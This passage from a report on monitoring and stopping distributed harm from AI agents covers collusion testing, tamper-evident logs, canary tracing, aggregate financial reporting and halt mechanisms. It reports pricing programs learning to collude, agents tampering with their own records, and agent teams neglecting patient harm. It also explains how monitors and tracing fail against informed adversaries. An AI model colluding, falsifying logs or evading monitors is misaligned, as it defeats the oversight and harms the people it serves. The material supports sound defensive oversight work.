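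The counterfactual is easiest to find in a simulation, because the tester knows the competitive price. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing algorithms in simulation before sellers use them. A tester could lower one seller's price and watch how the other responds. Matching the cut would prove little, because a competitive seller might do the same. It would be more suspicious if both sellers gradually returned to prices well above the competitive level.

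The result of a test for collusion depends on which partner a pricing program is paired with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. A short test with an unfamiliar partner could therefore pass a program that would soon learn to collude with a competitor.

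## What aggregate monitoring needs, and who can act on it

Aggregate monitoring needs a record of what agents did, a key to link the records, a measure of harm, access to records that other companies hold, and someone with the authority to respond. An operator that runs all the agents may already have most of these. When the agents belong to many owners, every requirement is harder to meet, and a gap in one can make the others useless.

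### Records and a measure of harm

The retailer's refund fault lasted 90 days. If the company had deleted its logs after 30 days, an investigator couldn't have found out when the fault began or what refunds looked like before it. Records need to cover the longest harm the operator hopes to find, plus a normal period before it as a baseline.

Logs are far cheaper to store than to read. If each of 10,000 agents writes a million tokens a day, or about 4 megabytes, a year of logs takes up about 15 terabytes, which costs a few hundred dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices. Wijk and colleagues spent about $300 in API credits per transcript on the Hugging Face incident, and at that price reading one transcript from each of the retailer's agents would cost about $3 million. So an operator has to choose a few figures to calculate for every action and save close reading for cases that seem to need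 it.

Those figures should measure harm as directly as possible, which affects what the log has to contain. An entry with only the time, the agent and the amount lets the retailer count refunds. If the entry also gives the customer's reason, a reviewer can compare the refund with the returns policy.

Agents may also tamper with their own records, as some did in small tests during the Hugging Face incident. Tomašev and colleagues propose an append-only log in which each entry contains a hash, a short code calculated from the entry before it. If anyone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry, so an auditor can detect the change. But an agent could still write a false entry, so it's better if the payment system records each refund independently.

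### Linking keys

A linking key can fail by leaving one actor's records unlinked or by linking the records of unrelated people.

| Linking key | How one actor's records end up apart | How unrelated records end up together |
|---|---|---|
| User ID | One person has several accounts | Colleagues share a login |
| Payment card | A card expires, or the service is free | A company pays for thousands of employees with one card |
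| Device | One person uses a phone and a laptop, or an agent moves between rented servers | Visitors to a library share a computer |
| Registered agent identity | An agent isn't registered, or one owner has several companies | One owner's unrelated projects look like a single project |

User IDs are the weakest key because a new one is usually free. Payment cards are harder to get in large numbers. Device identifiers may work fairly well for people but are poorly suited to agents, which often have no fixed machine.

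Registration would probably give the best key for grouping agents. In the market that Tomašev and colleagues propose, every agent has a unique cryptographic identifier in a central directory, tied to its owner's verified legal identity. An agent created by another agent is tied to that agent's owner. A register like this on Moltbook would let a monitor group all the agents that one person owns. The proposal doesn't cover agents outside the market, though, and no such register exists for the open internet.

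An operator can combine keys, for example by joining accounts that share either a card or a device. This finds more connections but also more false ones. If two strangers use the same library computer and each shares a card with a spouse, the monitor treats all four people as one.

For unplanned harm, it may be better to link activity by the shared resource it affects than by owner. A water authority needs to know which pumps draw on the same underground supply, but it can add up their readings without knowing who owns them, which is also much less intrusive.

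### Tracing an agent to its owner

When an unknown agent causes harm, the victim can see what the agent does and the company hosting its model knows which account is paying, but neither can easily link the behavior to the account. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people can halt AI systems, reports that Hugging Face stopped the July attack without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

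*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace an agent to the account running it. An authorised investigator puts a distinctive signal, called a canary, into something the agent will read, and notes the time. If a scam agent is chatting with a victim, for example, the investigator might add an unusual reference number to the victim's next reply. Model vendors then search their logs from around that time for the canary. The vendor that finds it can identify the account and warn its owner, slow the account down or suspend it. Each vendor searches its own logs, so the investigator never sees other users' conversations.

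Exact codes worked almost perfectly when the owner wasn't trying to hide. But ordinary software can lose a code, for instance when a phone agent's speech recognition mistranscribes it, so Chocron and colleagues also tested canaries made of broader properties, such as the topic and tone of a conversation. Each property is common, so the investigator chooses several at random, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain most of them.

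With five properties, vendors could recover 96 to 97% of the marked sessions, but the test also wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked conversations, 3.6% of unmarked hacking exercises and 10.6% of unmarked web pages. A stricter nine-property test for conversations reduced false matches to 0.2% but recovered only 79% of marked conversations.

If 10,000 conversations are under way during the search period, a rate of 1.5% means 150 innocent matches. A second round with new properties could reduce that to about 2 (10,000 × 0.015²) if the errors in the two rounds were independent. The real number would probably be higher, because a long conversation is more likely to match any set of properties.

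This method works only for models that a vendor hosts. In a test against an adversary who knew the full list of possible properties, recovery of marked conversations fell to 19%. The method also requires someone to have noticed the agent already, so it is more useful for following up an alarm than for raising one. An investigator who suspects a thousand agents could trace a few dozen and see whether they lead to the same account.

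### Adding up cash deposits

American banks have had to add up small cash transactions for decades. Under *Aggregation*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, a bank must treat cash transactions across all its domestic branches as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. If a bank knows that a customer deposited $4,000 in cash at each of three branches in one day, it must report a $12,000 deposit to the government.

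The rule depends on a good linking key. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for US bank examiners, says the report must include the number of the identity document that the bank checked, and that a note such as "known customer" isn't enough. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, has also had to advise banks on whether to treat separate businesses with one owner as one. In one ruling, a person's three companies had their own tax numbers and accounts, but the owner regularly used one company's money to pay the others' expenses. A register of AI agents would raise the same question about owners with several companies.

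The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) also bans structuring, which means arranging transactions to avoid a report, even if the money is legal. A similar rule could forbid people to divide an AI task among accounts to avoid a monitor. Investigators could then act on the splitting itself, but the rule would not apply to the irrigation pumps, because none of the farms is trying to avoid a monitor.

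Cash reporting can miss slow harm because the total restarts every business day and each bank adds up only its own transactions. A shop that takes in $9,000 a day can deposit $2.25 million in 250 days without triggering a report under this rule.

The system is expensive for what it finds. Banks file roughly 20 million of these reports a year, most of them about ordinary business. The threshold has been $10,000 since the early 1970s, although inflation has reduced its value by more than 80%. Privacy advocates object that banks report customers nobody suspects of a crime. The ban on structuring can also hurt innocent people. In 2013 the tax authority seized about $33,000 from the owner of a small restaurant in Iowa because she often deposited less than $10,000 at a time. It later dropped the case and returned the money.

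### Joining records across companies

The Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders on US stock and options markets, combines records from many companies. On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Regulators took almost five months to publish a full explanation, partly because the records were scattered among exchanges and brokers. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the exchanges to create the audit trail. Brokers and exchanges report every order, along with any change, cancellation or trade, normally by the next morning. An identifier links each investor's orders at different brokers, so an investigator can find a pattern that no broker could see alone.

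Running the system has cost more than $200 million a year, and critics expect investors to end up paying for it. They also worry that hackers could steal the data and that the government can examine the trades of people it has no reason to suspect. The SEC has responded by collecting less personal data. In 2020 it let brokers send a coded identifier instead of a social security number, and in February 2025 it stopped requiring most individual customers' names, addresses and birth years. The database can still use the coded identifier to link one person's orders.

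AI companies could copy that part of the design by sharing coded identifiers for suspicious accounts and revealing the owners only when an investigator has a good reason to ask. Bollinger and colleagues point out that many of the most useful records, such as internal API logs, are private and sit with cloud companies and API vendors, while different organisations look for safety problems. They recommend formal data-sharing agreements and an international monitor that is independent of AI developers and doesn't depend on industry funding. Even this monitor would see much less of an agent that runs entirely on its owner's hardware.

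### Ten harmful accounts in a million

Suppose a monitor covers a million accounts, of which 10 are harmful. It flags 90% of the harmful accounts and 1% of the harmless ones. That gives 9 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones. The chance that a flagged account is really harmful is

(10 × 0.9) ÷ (10 × 0.9 + 999,990 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0009

or about 1 in 1,100. If each review takes 15 minutes, reviewing every flag takes 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work for one person.

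Catching all 10 harmful accounts instead of 9 would hardly change this, because it depends mostly on the false alarm rate. For half of the flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only 9 accounts, or about one in 111,000. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built for split tasks was far from that standard, interrupting 1.47% of harmless conversations at its more cautious setting.

A second check can help. If it also flags 1% of harmless accounts and 90% of harmful ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, both checks will flag about 100 harmless accounts and 8 harmful ones. In practice the mistakes will often be related. For example, both checks may flag a security researcher who tests software for weaknesses.

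An operator shouldn't ban accounts automatically on evidence this weak, but could reasonably use a flag to decide where to look next. This weakness mostly disappears when the harm is as common as the retailer's unjustified refunds.

### Summaries instead of conversations

Reviewing 10,000 innocent accounts means that a person or an AI model reads 10,000 people's private conversations. Anthropic designed Clio, which it described in December 2024, to avoid this. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. A program then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. Clio discards groups with too few users and checks the descriptions for private information that the earlier steps missed. Analysts see only the descriptions and the size of each group.

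Clio can find harm spread over many accounts. Anthropic used it to discover a network of accounts that were using similar prompts to produce search engine spam, although few of the requests would have attracted attention on their own.

Clio's privacy protection depends on AI models leaving out private details, and nobody can guarantee that they always will. In 2025 researchers at Google published Urania, a similar system with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy, which means that the results would be almost the same if any one person's data were missing. A simple way to achieve this for a count is to add random noise. At a strict setting (a privacy parameter ε of 0.1), the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 accounts. A group of 1,000 accounts would still be obvious, but the noise could easily hide a group of 10.

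A system that hides individuals well will also hide 10 harmful accounts in a million. Summaries are good for finding widespread faults, large coordinated networks and changes over time, but finding one person who collects the parts of a harmful task over several months still requires account-level records.

The most reasonable compromise is for the operator to run summaries on everyone and open individual records only when there is specific evidence of harm. The operator should also log each time an employee opens one. A permanent inventory of what every user has learned is much harder to justify, because almost all users are innocent and the inventory would be valuable to a thief.

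### Can agents report problems themselves?

Agents see details of their work that an outside monitor may miss, so an operator might ask them to report problems. But agents seem to do this less reliably in teams. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams of agents can behave worse than single agents even when every member has had the same safety training. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

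In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The agents couldn't meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Treatment cost $4,000 and a discharge cost $500, so the lowest possible average was (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

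Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, and only 1 and 5 points with the remaining two. Agents in teams tended to stick to their own parts. They were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice.

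Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for people's tendency to do less when others could act. Perez describes a human case from February 2026, when a man became trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone used the stop button within about two minutes.

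When the manager appointed one agent as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of the code, the share of sepsis cases caught rose by about 26 percentage points on average across the models. A written safety specification from the manager alone added 15 points, and both together added 32. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

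Diffusion of responsibility seems to explain most of the gap on this task. The single agent's average advantage over the team fell from 24 points to 4 once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. However, the AI model that labelled these behaviours had access to how each run ended, which may have influenced the labels. On a second task, recommending news articles, the gap was 3 to 17 points and the same behaviours explained less of it. All the models were versions of Claude.

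Operators should therefore give one agent the explicit job of checking the combined result and a way to contact a person. This takes little effort and could catch faults that arise when separate pieces of work are combined. It's less useful when the agents can't observe the harm. For example, an agent that controls one irrigation pump can't report a falling water table unless someone gives it the measurements.

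### Choosing a response

Once the retailer knows it is losing $600,000 a day, it still has to decide what to do. Its agents grant 400,000 justified refunds and 30,000 unjustified ones every day.

| Response | Unjustified refunds still paid per day | Justified refunds delayed or refused per day |
|---|---|---|
| Halt one agent | 29,997 | 40 |
| Review a random 1% of refunds before payment | 29,700 | 4,000 |
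| Halve the number of refunds from every agent | 15,000 | 200,000 |
| Halt all agents | 0 | 400,000 |
| Correct the returns policy | 0 | 0 |

Halting one agent achieves almost nothing because the other 9,999 have the same fault. Halting all 10,000 stops the losses but also withholds $8 million a day from customers who are entitled to it. A full halt might be worthwhile for an hour while someone looks for the cause, but not for a week.

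Reviewing 1% of refunds also saves very little money directly, but it is valuable for what the reviewers learn. After reading a few dozen unjustified refunds, they would probably notice that most involve the same ambiguous sentence. The retailer could then correct that sentence and hold only the refunds that depend on it.

Changing a shared rule is the best response here, since one edit repairs every agent. But the fault also began with a change to a shared rule, and a hurried correction could make all 10,000 agents start refusing refunds that customers deserve. The retailer should first give the new wording to a random half of the agents and compare the two halves for a day. At the current rate of loss, that delay costs about $300,000, so the retailer may prefer a shorter trial.

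Slowing the agents looks bad in the table because refunds are harmless in themselves, whereas the pumping of irrigation water directly causes the harm. If every farm pumps 10% less, the water table falls more slowly and each farm loses only a little, while a general halt could kill the crops. For pricing agents, slowing might even remove some of the cause of the harm, because a seller gains more from cutting its price when rivals take longer to respond. But the same limit would delay price cuts that sellers make for ordinary reasons.

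### Where an agent can be stopped

Even a general halt may leave part of the activity running. Perez identifies six places where someone can interrupt an agent system, and different companies usually control them.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Other software may still carry out earlier instructions |
| The agent's connections to tools | The company using the agent | The agent may find another tool |
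| The server that runs the agent's program | That company or its cloud provider | The program can start again elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | Model provider | The agent's program keeps running, with requests already sent |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls cover buying chips, not running them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | A sudden cut can damage the logs |

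None of these reverses a payment or recalls a message. Perez adds a seventh place that the Hugging Face incident revealed, the channel agents use to communicate. Closing it could break up a coordinated group while letting each agent continue its own work, but it would have no effect on agents that never communicate, such as the retailer's.

A halt also has to be complete and reversible. Because an agent may have delegated jobs to others, Tomašev and colleagues want operators to track every delegated process. They also want operators to have a safe procedure for restarting if the halt was a mistake. The system has to check who is giving the order, too. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrator privileges to a stranger who had simply changed a display name to match the owner's.

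### Who may order a stop

Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. If one organisation runs every agent, as an insurer might to handle claims, it can halt them all. If several organisations have agreed to common rules, as in an online marketplace, they can respond only as those rules allow. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents.

Governments have done little to fill the gap. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. Only three of these, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, cover stopping an AI system while it is running. The EU's AI Act will require a stop button or similar procedure for high-risk systems, but it gives no public authority the power to use it. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to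 prevent imminent harm to life or body. Vietnam's law lets the authorities order a suspension after a serious incident.

These conditions suit sudden disasters better than slow ones. A water table that falls for eight years may never produce an imminent danger or a distinct incident. Perez gives the example of an AI assistant that drifts from its task one reasonable step at a time. No single step would justify stopping it, and the overall drift gives a regulator no legal ground to intervene.

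Perez also used two AI models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases that remained after screening. Where a stop had been possible, mostly legal authority was missing in economic and informational cases, and mostly the technical means in cases involving agents or physical harm. The sample contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so it probably includes few slow or thinly spread harms.

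Voluntary cooperation can work without legal authority, but it is fragile. Security companies, internet registries and other organisations worked together to contain Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008, but one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Governments can also use laws meant for other purposes, with clumsy results. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and full access didn't return until July 1.

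The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, is more precise. It would require large developers to be able to suspend "an identified use pattern" as well as a single account or a whole model. Suspending a use pattern is the most useful of the three for distributed harm, because it can cover thousands of accounts without affecting everyone else. The government could order a suspension only after an incident that meets the bill's definition.

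Perez proposes giving an agency the emergency power to order cloud companies and other infrastructure providers to interrupt particular agents. Each order would state its reasons and the conditions for restarting, and would expire after a short time unless the agency renewed it. But this power, too, would require serious and imminent harm. A regulator dealing with slow harm usually has time to publish its evidence and hear objections before it acts. It needs a legal trigger based on a total, such as the level of the water table, so that it doesn't have to wait for an emergency.
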